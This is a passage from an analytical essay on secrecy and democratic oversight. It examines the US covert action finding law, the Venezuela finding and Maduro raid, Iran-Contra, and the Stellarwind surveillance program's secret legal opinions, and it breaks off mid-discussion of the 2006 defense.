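If a president wants the CIA to secretly fund an opposition radio station in a dictatorship, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to determine in a written finding that the operation is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding may come up to 48 hours after the decision, but someone must record the decision when the president makes it. No agency may spend money on the operation without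 a finding.

Apart from that emergency exception, a finding can't authorize anything that has already happened, so a president can't sign one later to protect subordinates who acted without it. If a CIA officer had been paying the station for a month without permission, the president could approve the next payment but not the earlier ones.

The president also could not use a finding to get around a statute banning all aid to the station's owners. But the rule against authorizing illegal acts doesn't mention foreign law, which covert operations presumably break often.

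The finding must list every government agency that will take a significant part in the operation. It must also disclose whether the president expects outsiders, such as a friendly government or a wealthy exile, to help pay for the operation or carry it out, but it doesn't have to name them. Government contractors generally don't count as outsiders.

The president must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the operation begins. The president may tell only the eight congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight after determining that extraordinary circumstances make this essential and giving written reasons. Since Congress tightened this exception in 2010, the other committee members must also learn that a finding exists and receive a general description of it. Every 180 days, the president must either give them access to the finding or explain again to the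 eight leaders why access is still restricted. The president must also report significant changes to the operation, such as a decision to give rifles to the station's listeners.

Under the statute, a president who tells nobody in Congress beforehand must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The quoted phrase dates from 1974, and the statute still doesn't define it.

Lastly, no covert action may be "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The CIA could not, for example, use the station to plant a story in American newspapers before an election. But because the ban depends on intent, the president has not necessarily broken it if American reporters pick up a false story from the station without encouragement, even though their readers are just as misled.

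### An open law for hidden acts

Findings are the clearest example of what Thompson called second-order publicity. Congress passed the rules for them openly and has amended them several times, and anyone can read them. A citizen who reads section 3093 learns that the government sometimes tries to influence other countries in secret, that the president must personally approve each attempt, and that leading members of both parties should hear about it. Most covert actions are therefore shallow secrets, more like the unmarked police cars than the atomic bomb.

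The scheme also does well by other theorists' standards. Mokrosinska could say that a secret operation has democratic authority if the president follows a procedure that citizens know and accept. Pozen would presumably approve of telling the president's political opponents before the operation begins. The scheme makes it hard for the president to deny an operation to Congress, while still letting the government deny it to foreigners.

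The main weakness of findings as a model is that the law permits so much. The definition of covert action covers attempts to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad", which includes both paying for a radio station and overthrowing a government. People who accept the first may be appalled by the second. The president in the tanker example could argue that cooling the planet influences economic conditions abroad, though Congress is unlikely to have meant that. A secret project to transform work inside the United States would be even harder to fit into the definition.

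### Notice, consent and the limits of the definition

A congressional leader who learns of a finding under the Gang of Eight rule usually cannot ask staff experts whether the plan makes sense, and can hardly object in public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but a speech there could end the operation and get someone killed. A Congressional Research Service guide describes some notifications as briefings without written records or note-taking. A later version of the guide (Congressional Research Service, 2019) cites observers who called some limited notifications oral and "often cursory". Such a leader knows more about the plan than Senator Thomas knew about fission in 1944, but may be nearly as dependent on the people proposing it.

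Under the U.S. Code, the president must notify the congressional intelligence committees of an intelligence activity but does not need their approval to start it. Members who object can try to change the president's mind in private. Congress can also deny money for the activity, and the agencies must then stop funding it. But when only eight members have been told, they cannot pass a spending bill by themselves, and the others cannot vote against an operation they don't know about.

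A defender of the rules could answer that giving eight legislators a veto would be worse, because it would let a few people in a closed room block an elected president's foreign policy. That objection is reasonable, but it is also a reason to be careful about treating the eight legislators' silence as Congress's approval.

Some secret operations don't legally count as covert actions. The statutory definition excludes intelligence gathering and "traditional" military, diplomatic and law enforcement activities, but the section doesn't define "traditional." The executive branch initially decides how to classify an operation, which can determine whether the president needs to issue a finding.

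Turse (2026), in *Trump's Secret Wars on the World Keep Expanding*, blames both the covert action statute and a separate military authority known as 127e for hiding how many conflicts the country is in. He counts more than 20 wars, armed conflicts and military interventions during President Trump's two terms. Many were public knowledge, so the figure does not measure how much the government hid. But his criticism is useful because it covers both operations that meet the legal definition of covert action and military operations that fall outside it. The statute lets the CIA fight in secret if the president signs a finding, while the military can sometimes operate with little publicity without one.

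### The Venezuela finding

On October 15, 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Trump had authorized the CIA to take covert action in Venezuela, and Trump confirmed it the same day. According to the Associated Press (2025), he said he did so because Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and because drugs were coming from there. He would not say whether the CIA could act against the country's president, Nicolás Maduro.

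*Trump says he has authorized covert CIA action in Venezuela*, a *Washington Post* report published in the Daily Herald, called Trump's confirmation "highly unusual", but the details of the CIA's new powers remained unclear. Elliott Abrams, who had run Venezuela policy in Trump's first term, pointed out that covert action need not involve shooting, and some congressional aides wondered whether the plans were meant mainly to frighten Maduro's government. Americans knew that their president had authorized covert action in Venezuela, but not whether he had approved propaganda or a coup.

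A CIA team had been in Venezuela since August, collecting information about Maduro, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026). If the team did nothing else, it didn't need a finding, because the definition of covert action excludes intelligence gathering.

On December 24 a CIA drone hit a dock that American officials thought a Venezuelan gang was using. The Intercept (2025) reported that the attack killed nobody and was the first known American attack on Venezuelan territory. Trump mentioned it in a radio interview two days later but afterwards declined to say whether the CIA or the military had carried it out. An Associated Press report in Newsday suggested that he might have expected lawmakers to scrutinize a CIA strike less than a military one.

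On January 3, 2026, ten days after the dock strike, American forces attacked targets across Venezuela, captured Maduro and his wife, and took them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, told Semafor that the Gang of Eight had not heard about the raid in advance. The administration argued that the raid was a law enforcement operation with military help, according to Scripps News.

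On that description, the raid was not a covert action. Trump also announced it himself, and the definition covers only operations in which the government means to hide its role. The United States went from a secret finding to openly removing a president in less than three months, and the covert action statute probably did not require advance notice of the raid, the most important step.

### The six questions

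Trump publicly admitted approving the CIA's action, so nobody will have to infer his role from euphemisms, as the Church Committee tried to do with Eisenhower's. The law required him to report the finding only to the congressional intelligence committees or, at a minimum, the Gang of Eight, and it did not give them a veto.

Section 3093 is a public law that plainly provides for presidents to approve covert actions, so the public had, in a broad sense, allowed secrets of this kind. It is less clear that the public had accepted a secret attempt to remove a foreign leader, though the law's wording is broad enough to include one and Congress has not excluded it in the half century since the Church Committee's report.

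It is hard to say whether a statute authorized the action, because section 3093 is written as a restriction, under which the president "may not authorize" a covert action without meeting its conditions. It could be read as only limiting a power that presidents already claim. But Congress also funds covert action and regulates it in detail, so a president who follows the rules has a good argument that Congress has implicitly authorized it, which would put the action in Jackson's strongest category. The raid had less statutory support. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, first questioned it because Congress had not voted for it. Less than two hours later, after a call from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, he said it probably fell within the president's own constitutional powers.

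A president can cancel a finding but often can't reverse its effects. The CIA can quickly stop funding a radio station, but it may be impossible to restore a government that has fallen. The statute lists factors for deciding whether a new step under an old finding is significant enough to report, including the risk to life, the cost and the likely diplomatic damage from exposure, but it doesn't list whether the step can be undone.

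Disclosure produced arguments in Congress but, at least at first, no binding limits. By January 12, 2026, both chambers had considered resolutions to end hostilities with Venezuela but approved none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro* (2026), although the Senate had voted on January 8 to advance another. The Washington Times (2026) reported that members of both parties who had received classified briefings wanted the administration to explain more to the public, and that Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, thought it fair to ask for the legal justification. In September, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, publicly credited the agency's cyber center with a "flawless intelligence picture" before the raid, according to Defense One's *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says* (2026).

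## Iran-Contra: private operators with a secret presidential approval

In 1985 and 1986, staff of the National Security Council (NSC) ran two secret operations. One sold American missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. The other armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. President Reagan signed findings for the missile sales, but none for the help the Contras received after Congress cut off their military funding. A private network worked on both operations, and its owners had little way of knowing how much the president had approved.

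### Three findings for the missiles

In the summer of 1985, Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran in return for seven American hostages. The United States had an arms embargo against Iran, and Secretary of State George Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger objected to the sales. According to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987), Reagan authorized Israel to go ahead anyway, without signing a finding or telling Congress. Israel shipped 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September, and one hostage was released. In November it shipped 18 anti-aircraft missiles with the CIA's help, but this time no hostage was released.

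The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, then pressed the White House for a finding. On December 5, John Poindexter, the new national security adviser, took one to Reagan's daily briefing, and Reagan signed it. The finding retroactively approved a shipment, a practice Congress later made illegal, and the only purpose given was trading arms for hostages. According to a chapter of the committees' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the original went into a safe at the NSC and nobody made a copy, even for the CIA. Two days later Reagan discussed the sales with Shultz, Weinberger and McMahon, and by Weinberger's and McMahon's accounts, the finding did not come up.

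Weinberger argued at that meeting that more sales would be illegal. Shultz recalled Reagan answering that Americans would never forgive him if he failed to free the hostages "over this legal question". Weinberger replied with a joke about prison visiting hours. Shultz took Reagan's remark as frustration rather than a proposal to break the law.

Poindexter destroyed the December 1985 finding in November 1986, as the sales were becoming public. He testified that it would have caused Reagan "significant political embarrassment". It was also evidence that the administration had known about the November 1985 shipment, which he and others were trying to hide. Anyone who had relied on the finding for protection could no longer have shown it to a prosecutor.

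In January 1986, the CIA's general counsel, Stanley Sporkin, edited a new finding to let Reagan choose between the usual clause on notifying Congress and one withholding notification. According to *Iran-Contra Affair*, Oliver North, the Marine lieutenant colonel who managed the operation for the NSC, kept only the second clause. On January 6, Reagan signed a draft that Poindexter had brought only for discussion.

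Reagan signed the final version of the finding on January 17. Israel's sales of American weapons might have violated the Arms Export Control Act, so the United States would now sell the missiles itself, through the CIA. In the text, published as *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale* (Los Angeles Times, 1987), Reagan directed CIA director William Casey "to refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until he said otherwise. The stated purposes were to establish a more moderate government in Iran, obtain intelligence, and free the hostages. The finding allowed help to unnamed "third parties" but contained nothing about private profits or Nicaragua.

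By November 1986, Iran had received about 2,000 anti-tank missiles and a supply of spare parts, and three hostages had come home.

### The war Congress had stopped paying for

Congress at first paid for the CIA's support of the Contras, which Reagan had authorized in findings. Many members turned against the program in 1984, after learning that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors. That October, Reagan signed a spending bill containing the strictest of the Boland Amendments, a series of limits named after Representative Edward Boland. It barred the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations in Nicaragua. A version passed in December 1985, which lasted until October 1986, allowed communications equipment and some advice but still no weapons.

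Reagan told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul". He and his aides secretly raised $34 million from other countries, mostly from Saudi Arabia. Private donors gave another $2.7 million.

North's lawyers later argued that the amendments, which never name the NSC, did not cover it. Lawrence Walsh, the court-appointed independent counsel investigating the affair, disagreed. Walsh's *The Operational Conspiracy* points out that the NSC directs the CIA, that the Defense Department paid North's salary, and that the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica helped North. While Congress was negotiating the 1985 version, Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether it would stop the NSC from soliciting money for the Contras, and Representative Lee Hamilton said it would.

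Walsh seems to have the better argument, since Congress would have gained little by moving a war from the CIA to a less experienced office. Even if Walsh was wrong, Reagan's own orders required the president's written approval for any covert operation, and he had not given it for this one. The officials also behaved as if they doubted their legal position. In September 1985, Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, assured Hamilton that North had nothing to do with the Contras' funds or military plans. Hamilton, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said he was willing to take McFarlane at his word, and the committee dropped the matter.

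### The Enterprise

At Casey's suggestion, North recruited Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general. With his business partner Albert Hakim, an Iranian-born American, Secord created a private organization called the Enterprise. It consisted of shell companies with Swiss bank accounts, and by 1986 it had several cargo planes, a ship, a runway in Costa Rica and more than 20 full-time employees. Its members communicated through encryption machines from the National Security Agency. North approved the major purchases, and when Secord and a subcontractor disagreed about who owned the planes, North settled the dispute.

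North testified that Casey wanted an "off-the-shelf" organization that could pay for its own covert operations around the world. Congress could not have stopped such an organization by refusing to fund it. Casey had died before North testified, and almost all the evidence of his plan came from North, who used it in his own defense.

The missile sales could provide the money. In February 1986, Iran's middleman paid the Enterprise $10 million for 1,000 missiles, which the Enterprise bought from the CIA for $3.7 million. North had negotiated the price of $10,000 per missile but told the CIA that Secord would receive only $6,000 per missile, according to *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter of Walsh's final report.

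The use of missile money for the Contras became known as the diversion. In an abridged edition of their report, the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988) put it at $3.8 million or more. In late November 1985, just before the first money from the sales arrived, the Enterprise had about $1 million in cash. It then received $2.4 million in donations for the Contras but spent $7.2 million on them, so the remaining $3.8 million must have come from the missiles. Walsh, counting from February 1986, found $3.6 million that he could have proved at trial, and probably at least $1.1 million more.

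Both investigations found that the Enterprise made about $16 million on the sales after expenses. Walsh held that all of it belonged to the United States, because the Enterprise had sold government property as the government's agent.

Most of this money never reached the Contras, although Poindexter testified that he thought all of it did. Secord, Hakim and an associate took about $4.4 million in commissions on other arms sales, mainly to the Contras. Their average markup was 38 percent, though Secord claimed it was 20. They created a shell company with a name almost identical to their Portuguese supplier's so that the Contras would not notice. Secord and Hakim took another $2.2 million for business ventures and personal expenses, including payments on Secord's Porsche.

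### What the operators could know

Hakim testified that he was not sure whether he and Secord were deciding how to spend the Enterprise's money or whether North was, as a government official. In his view, whoever designed the organization could treat it as private or not, as was convenient. Secord told Congress that he had been doing his duty as he saw it.

The private operators had some reason to believe they were working for the president. They took instructions from an officer on his staff, and an American ambassador helped them. From January 1986 they were also selling missiles from the Army's stocks under a finding the president had signed. They could naturally have assumed that he had approved the Contra operation too.

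Suppose a foreman shows a roofer the owner's signed order for a new roof, then asks the roofer to overcharge for it and build a garage with the extra money. The foreman says the owner knows. Because the order for the roof is real, the roofer is more likely to believe the foreman about the garage.

Secord testified that North claimed to have discussed the diversion with Reagan, but North admitted that he had made this up to improve Secord's morale. North had assumed that Reagan approved, but Poindexter testified that he had authorized the diversion himself and kept it from the president. If Poindexter was telling the truth, Secord was relying on a presidential approval that did not exist.

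The finding cannot explain all of the operators' confidence, because Secord had been selling arms to the Contras for more than a year before Reagan signed it. The White House gave the operation credibility in other ways. North and a fund-raiser, for example, offered some donors a private meeting and a photograph with Reagan if they gave enough.

In written answers to Walsh, Reagan said he had no specific knowledge of Secord's role and had not authorized any profits, according to the Independent Counsel. North's memo explaining the January finding described an "agent" of the CIA but did not mention that this agent would keep more than 60 percent of the money. So even a company acting under a president's signed approval may not know what he thought he was approving.

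Hakim also negotiated with Iran for the United States. He and Secord promised a plan to get Kuwait to release 17 prisoners convicted for attacks that included the bombing of the American embassy there. When Shultz told Reagan about the promise, Reagan reacted "like he had been kicked in the belly".

Secord and Hakim would have struggled to check what they had permission to do, because the finding was secret and North was lying to them as well as to Congress. But the Boland Amendments were public laws, and the profits gave both men a reason not to ask many questions.

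### How the government disowned them

On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's planes, killing three crew members. The survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, told his captors he was delivering supplies for the CIA, according to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022). Reagan and several officials denied that the government had any connection with the flight.

One of the operation's managers said the families of the two dead pilots would get $60,000 each, but they never did. The Enterprise, which had more than $5 million at the time, sent $3,000 in cash to a funeral home for one pilot and $6,000, two months' pay, to Hasenfus's wife. Hakim had also set aside $200,000, which he first described as a death benefit for pilots and later as money for North's wife if North died.

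On November 3, a Lebanese magazine revealed the missile sales. Attorney General Edwin Meese's staff then found a memo on the diversion that North had failed to shred, and Meese announced the diversion on November 25. Poindexter resigned, and North learned from the televised announcement that he had lost his White House job. How quickly officials dropped one of their own suggests that private operators could not expect more loyalty.

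### Arguments over the president's power

Three weeks later, OLC defended Reagan's decision not to tell Congress as consistent with the duty to report "in a timely fashion". In its *Memorandum Opinion for the Attorney General* (1986), OLC argued that secret diplomacy is central to presidential power, so a president could wait at least until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success. That is reasonable for a rescue about to begin, but a president could use the same argument to stay silent for years about a negotiation that keeps failing.

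Kurtz (1986), in *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*, pointed out that the law also set no penalty for a president who reported late. In 1989 William Barr, then head of OLC, interpreted the opinion more narrowly in a letter he drafted. According to Rostow (1989), in *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action*, the letter described a power to delay notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life.

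The majority on the committees concluded in November 1987 that officials had evaded the Constitution's most important check on the executive, Congress's control over money. They criticized the administration for letting private citizens with a financial interest conduct diplomacy. They rejected the excuse that Congress might leak. By North's account, the press in Nicaragua, Cuba and the Soviet Union knew about the Contra operation, so the secrecy mainly kept Congress uninformed. The majority held Reagan ultimately responsible, writing that if he did not know what his advisers were doing, "he should have".

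Eight Republicans, including Representative Dick Cheney, dissented. They accused the majority of "hysterical conclusions" (Los Angeles Times, *Final Iran-Contra Report Says Reagan Failed Duty*) and accepted Reagan's view that the affair involved only "mistakes" (Los Angeles Times, *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*). They also argued that no one had violated the Boland Amendments and that many of the central actions "fall into the constitutionally protected category" (quoted in a White House memo, Raul (1987), in *Declassification of Report/House Minority*). They relied on *Curtiss-Wright*, which describes the president as the "sole organ" of foreign policy. On this view, Congress can refuse to fund a policy but cannot stop a president from negotiating secretly with Iranians or asking friendly governments to help the Contras.

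The dissenters' argument is strongest for diplomacy, where a leak could have led to hostages being killed. It is weaker for the missiles, which were public property. It also depends on the president having made the decision, and Reagan said he had not known about the diversion, so the diversion is hard to defend as a use of his powers. His accounts of the wider Contra operation conflicted. In October 1986 he said he "did not know the exact particulars", and the following May he said it "was my idea".

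### The prosecutions

Walsh charged fourteen people, according to *More Details of the Iran Contra Scandal*. His main charge was that North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim had conspired to defraud the United States, partly by deceiving Congress. The Boland Amendments carried no criminal penalties, but Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled that the alleged conspiracy was a crime. The administration then refused to declassify information that Walsh needed for the trial, and he had to drop the charge against North. As a result, a jury never decided whether the operation, which the executive branch had also kept secret from Congress, was a criminal conspiracy.

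Secord and Hakim pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Juries convicted North and Poindexter, but an appeals court overturned the convictions because testimony the two men had given Congress under immunity might have influenced the trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned others in 1992. Walsh found "no credible evidence" that Reagan had broken a criminal law but concluded that he had "set the stage" for other people's crimes, as Lardner and Pincus reported in the *Washington Post*.

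### The six questions

| | Missile sales to Iran | Arms for the Contras |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | Reagan, at first without a finding | North and Poindexter; Reagan supported the aim but signed no finding |
| Who knew? | A few senior officials, the Israelis, the Iranians and the operators | NSC staff, some CIA officers and diplomats, foreign donors and the operators |
| Had the public allowed secrets of this kind? | Covert action in general, yes; but public policy was against arming Iran | No, Congress had publicly banned military aid |
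| Did a statute cover it? | Disputed, especially for the 1985 shipments | No, and the Boland Amendments probably forbade it |
| Could anyone undo it? | Officials could stop the sales but not recover the missiles | Officials could stop the flights but not reverse the deaths |
| What happened on disclosure? | Investigations, and an OLC opinion defending the delay in telling Congress | Denials, investigations and prosecutions |

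In October 1986, Congress was completing a bill that provided $100 million to resume military aid to the Contras. Members could approve this future aid without ratifying what the Enterprise had been doing, because officials were still denying the government's role and, as far as members knew, the government had never run such an operation.

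## Stellarwind: surveillance approved on a secret legal opinion

President George W. Bush approved the surveillance program code-named Stellarwind in writing 43 times between October 2001 and December 2006, and a senior government lawyer certified every approval. His authorization was therefore clear, whereas the men who ran the Enterprise could not be sure what President Reagan had approved. But the legal reasoning behind the certifications was secret, like the program itself. For the first year and a half, it came from a single lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, and almost nobody who could have corrected him knew what he was writing.

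### What the NSA wanted and what the law allowed

Dick Cheney, who had joined the dissent from the Iran-Contra report, was vice president during the attacks of September 11, 2001. Soon afterwards, he asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could do more to prevent another attack. Its director, Michael Hayden, said it could not without new powers, and then told the White House which powers would help. This account comes from a joint report by the internal watchdogs of the five bodies involved (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009).

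Under the resulting program, the NSA intercepted the content of international phone calls and emails when it had grounds to link one party to terrorism. It also collected phone and email metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. It gathered this metadata in bulk so that analysts could start with a suspect's number, find the numbers it had called, and then find the numbers those had called. In August 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would see only about one in four million of the phone records it held.

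The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) was a legal obstacle to Stellarwind. When Congress passed it, most international calls traveled by satellite, and the act left the government fairly free to intercept those unless it was targeting a particular American inside the country. The rules for tapping a wire in the United States were much stricter. Telephone technology had changed a great deal by 2001, as the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General explains in *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). To tap a wire, the government generally had to show the FISA court probable cause that its target was a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target was using that particular phone or account. In an emergency, the attorney general could approve 72 hours of surveillance before the court ruled, but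 only if it met the same standard. Officials who violated the act risked criminal penalties.

Hayden thought this process was too slow, and some members of Congress seemed ready to change it. Within days of the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president conduct foreign intelligence surveillance without a court order. On September 20 the NSA's general counsel wrote to Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, asking whether the idea had merit. The inspectors general found no reply, and two weeks after the letter Bush authorized the surveillance himself.

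### Forty-three approvals

David Addington, Cheney's counsel, drafted the first authorization, which Bush signed on October 4, 2001. Hayden advised Addington, but nobody else from the NSA took part, not even its general counsel. For the program's first month, the president's order, read literally, let the NSA intercept calls made entirely within the United States if it had probable cause to think one party was a terrorist. Hayden didn't realize this until Addington mentioned it while they were discussing the renewal. Hayden said that the NSA was a foreign intelligence agency and would not collect such calls, and Addington changed the next version.

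Authorizations usually lasted 30 to 45 days. Before each one expired, CIA analysts wrote a memorandum on the current terrorist threat, at first without knowing what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph, supplied by the White House, recommending that the president authorize the surveillance. If CIA lawyers thought a draft made a weak case, they could ask the analysts for more about the threat. The director and the secretary of defense signed the finished memorandum. Staff at the office that later took over the job called these documents the "scary memos", according to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, the public version of the joint report.

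OLC then advised whether the threat was serious enough to make warrantless searches reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Finally, the attorney general certified the authorization "as to form and legality".

Frequent renewal is a safeguard because it forces a president to keep deciding whether to continue a program. But the memoranda mostly addressed whether terrorists still threatened the country, and did not routinely assess whether the program had helped against earlier threats. The program could therefore be renewed even if it had never worked.

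No law required the attorney general's certificate. Patrick Philbin, a Justice Department lawyer who later reviewed the program, thought one purpose of the certificate was to keep the program from looking like "a rogue operation". Gonzales gave three reasons for having it: it reassured the NSA, it reassured the private companies that cooperated, and for "purely political considerations" it would be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated. The signature provided legitimacy in Weber's descriptive sense, because it helped the people who knew of it believe the program was proper.

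Attorney General John Ashcroft signed the first certificate on the day he learned of the program. According to his adviser Daniel Levin, Ashcroft said someone pushed the document in front of him and told him to sign it. Ashcroft declined to speak to investigators, so they had only Levin's secondhand account.

### Yoo's opinion and its missing readers

OLC had not written an opinion on the program when Bush first authorized it. John Yoo, a deputy at the office, had analyzed a hypothetical surveillance program, but he did not finish an opinion on the real one until November 2, four weeks after the program began.

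Yoo admitted that the authorization was "in tension with FISA", which is by its own terms the only statutory way to conduct this kind of surveillance. But he argued that if FISA bound the president in this way, it would unconstitutionally infringe the president's powers as commander in chief. He therefore treated the act as a "safe harbor", meaning that a president who followed it was certainly acting lawfully, but could also go outside it to protect national security.

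Yoo supported this reading with a rule called constitutional avoidance. If a statute can reasonably mean two things, and one of them would raise serious constitutional problems, courts choose the other. Yoo wrote that Congress had not clearly stated that it wanted to restrict the president's national security searches, so FISA had to be read as not restricting them. The surveillance still had to be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. He thought it was, partly because the government may search people who cross the border, and partly because national security outweighed the callers' privacy.

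Yoo's successors found serious gaps in this argument. FISA allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section makes it hard to maintain that Congress never clearly addressed a wartime president's powers, and Yoo did not mention it. He also left out *Youngstown*, in which Justice Jackson warned about presidents who defy a statute. His account of the facts did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing.

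Yoo repeated the clear-statement argument in a February 2002 memorandum. OLC disowned the argument in January 2009 as "not supported by convincing reasoning", according to a page that the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2016) reissued with fewer redactions.

Yoo's opinion omitted the strongest points against it, which makes it much harder to defend than his broad view of presidential power. A good lawyer could still defend that view, and one of Yoo's critics later defended a narrower version of it. To catch omissions, OLC routinely had two deputies review each opinion before it went to the head of the office. But Yoo was the only OLC lawyer the White House had cleared for the program. Jay Bybee, who became head of the office that November, learned from the news years later what Yoo, his deputy, had been working on. Ashcroft asked the White House to clear his deputy,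 Larry Thompson, but it never did.

The NSA's lawyers were not allowed to read the opinion either, even though they were helping to apply it. When the agency's general counsel asked for a copy, Addington refused and read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure telephone. Pozen's point that officials have to read the secret laws they apply therefore does not hold here.

The White House had a reason to tell few people, since terrorists who learned of the program might have changed how they communicated. But it let the NSA clear operational staff at three agencies, and a second lawyer at OLC would have added little risk. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded it had contributed to the errors.

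### The revolt of March 2004

Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Philbin to advise Ashcroft in his place. Philbin visited the NSA three times that summer to learn how the program worked. In August he told Ashcroft that Yoo's reasoning was flawed but his conclusions were probably right, so Ashcroft could keep signing while Philbin wrote a new opinion.

Philbin also insisted that the White House clear Jack Goldsmith, who became head of OLC in October. Goldsmith's briefing lasted about five minutes, and afterwards he said the program didn't seem so bad. He changed his mind after studying it for three weeks. In December he and Philbin took their doubts to Addington and Gonzales, who said they would end the program if the problems proved serious enough. Goldsmith also asked them to clear James Comey, the new deputy attorney general. They resisted for weeks, but Comey learned of the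 program in February 2004 and agreed with Goldsmith and Philbin.

On March 4, a week before the authorization ran out, Comey explained the problems to Ashcroft over lunch, and Ashcroft agreed with him. Three hours later Ashcroft fell seriously ill and went to the hospital, leaving Comey with his powers. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin then told the White House that Yoo's opinions did not cover everything the NSA was doing, and that they themselves could not support some of it. Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension, and Goldsmith refused to recommend one. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin were not invited to a meeting on March 9, where Cheney suggested that Bush might have to go ahead without the Justice Department. The FBI director, Robert Mueller, replied that he "could have a problem with that".

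On the afternoon of March 10, Cheney and other officials briefed the congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight on the dispute, without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales later said the leaders' consensus was to continue the program, and the joint report gives no other account of their conclusion.

That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, went to see Ashcroft in intensive care, carrying the new authorization in an envelope. Comey had heard they were coming and got there first, with Goldsmith and Philbin. By Comey's account, Ashcroft told the visitors his objections to the program, then said they didn't matter because he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey. Mueller arrived moments after Gonzales and Card left, and described Ashcroft in his notes as "feeble, barely articulate, clearly stressed".

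Bush signed the authorization the next morning, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general. In it, Bush also declared that all the earlier authorizations had been lawful exercises of his constitutional powers. The 1991 ban on retroactive findings did not cover intelligence gathering. Gonzales told Goldsmith by phone that the president had interpreted the law and the Justice Department should not contradict him.

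Comey, Goldsmith, Mueller and several others considered resigning. On March 12 Mueller drafted a letter by hand, withdrawing the FBI from the program and saying he would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue. Bush took Comey aside the same day. Comey came away thinking that nobody had fully informed the president of the department's objections, although the president's staff had known about them for weeks. Bush said he needed until May 6, and that he would shut the program down if Congress had not changed FISA by then. After hearing from Mueller too, Bush told him to work out the legal problems with Comey.

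The argument went on for another week. Comey let the FBI keep cooperating because Goldsmith advised him that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch. Gonzales wrote to Comey on March 16 that Bush had settled the question "definitively". But Bush modified the authorization on March 19 and April 2. Much of what he changed is redacted in the versions released in 2015, but one change limited the interception of content to al-Qaeda, its affiliates, and any other terrorist groups that the president found to be in armed conflict with the United States and threatening to attack it.

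Dissent inside the executive branch therefore changed the program, more than two years after it began. It probably worked because so many resignations at once would have been impossible to hide. The officials could not appeal to a court or win a vote, but by resigning they could make the public ask what was going on.

### Goldsmith's opinion

On May 6, 2004, Goldsmith signed a new opinion, OLC's *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004). It runs to more than 100 pages and covers the program as Bush had modified it. It differs from Yoo's opinion mainly in starting from an action Congress had taken.

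In September 2001 Congress had authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. Goldsmith argued that FISA must be read together with this resolution. Armies have long intercepted enemy messages in wartime, so in his view the vote for force against al-Qaeda also expressly permitted the president to intercept its communications, whatever FISA required in ordinary times.

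Goldsmith had two fallback arguments. If the resolution did not expressly permit the surveillance, it at least made the law ambiguous, and constitutional avoidance then favored the reading that let the surveillance continue. If FISA still prohibited the surveillance, the statute was unconstitutional as applied to intercepting enemy communications during an armed conflict. He also concluded that the interceptions were reasonable under the Fourth Amendment and that the amendment did not protect metadata.

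This opinion was better than Yoo's, and narrower, because most of it applied only to an enemy that Congress had named. But it was still secret law. A citizen who read FISA in 2004 would have concluded that the NSA needed a court order to tap an American's international calls, and could not have known that the executive branch had decided otherwise.

### The defense of January 2006

The *New York Times* revealed part of the program on December 16, 2005. Bush confirmed the next day that the NSA had been intercepting international communications of people with links to al-Qaeda, but the government kept the bulk collection of metadata secret. On January 19, 2006, the Justice Department published a white paper that made much of Goldsmith's reasoning public. FISA prohibits surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and the department argued that the 2001 resolution was such a statute, which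 would put the program in Jackson's strongest category of presidential power.

The claim has some merit. A resolution that lets the president bomb al-Qaeda presumably also lets him intercept its communications. In 2004 the Supreme Court had accepted that the same resolution allowed the military to detain enemy fighters, although its text never mentions detention.

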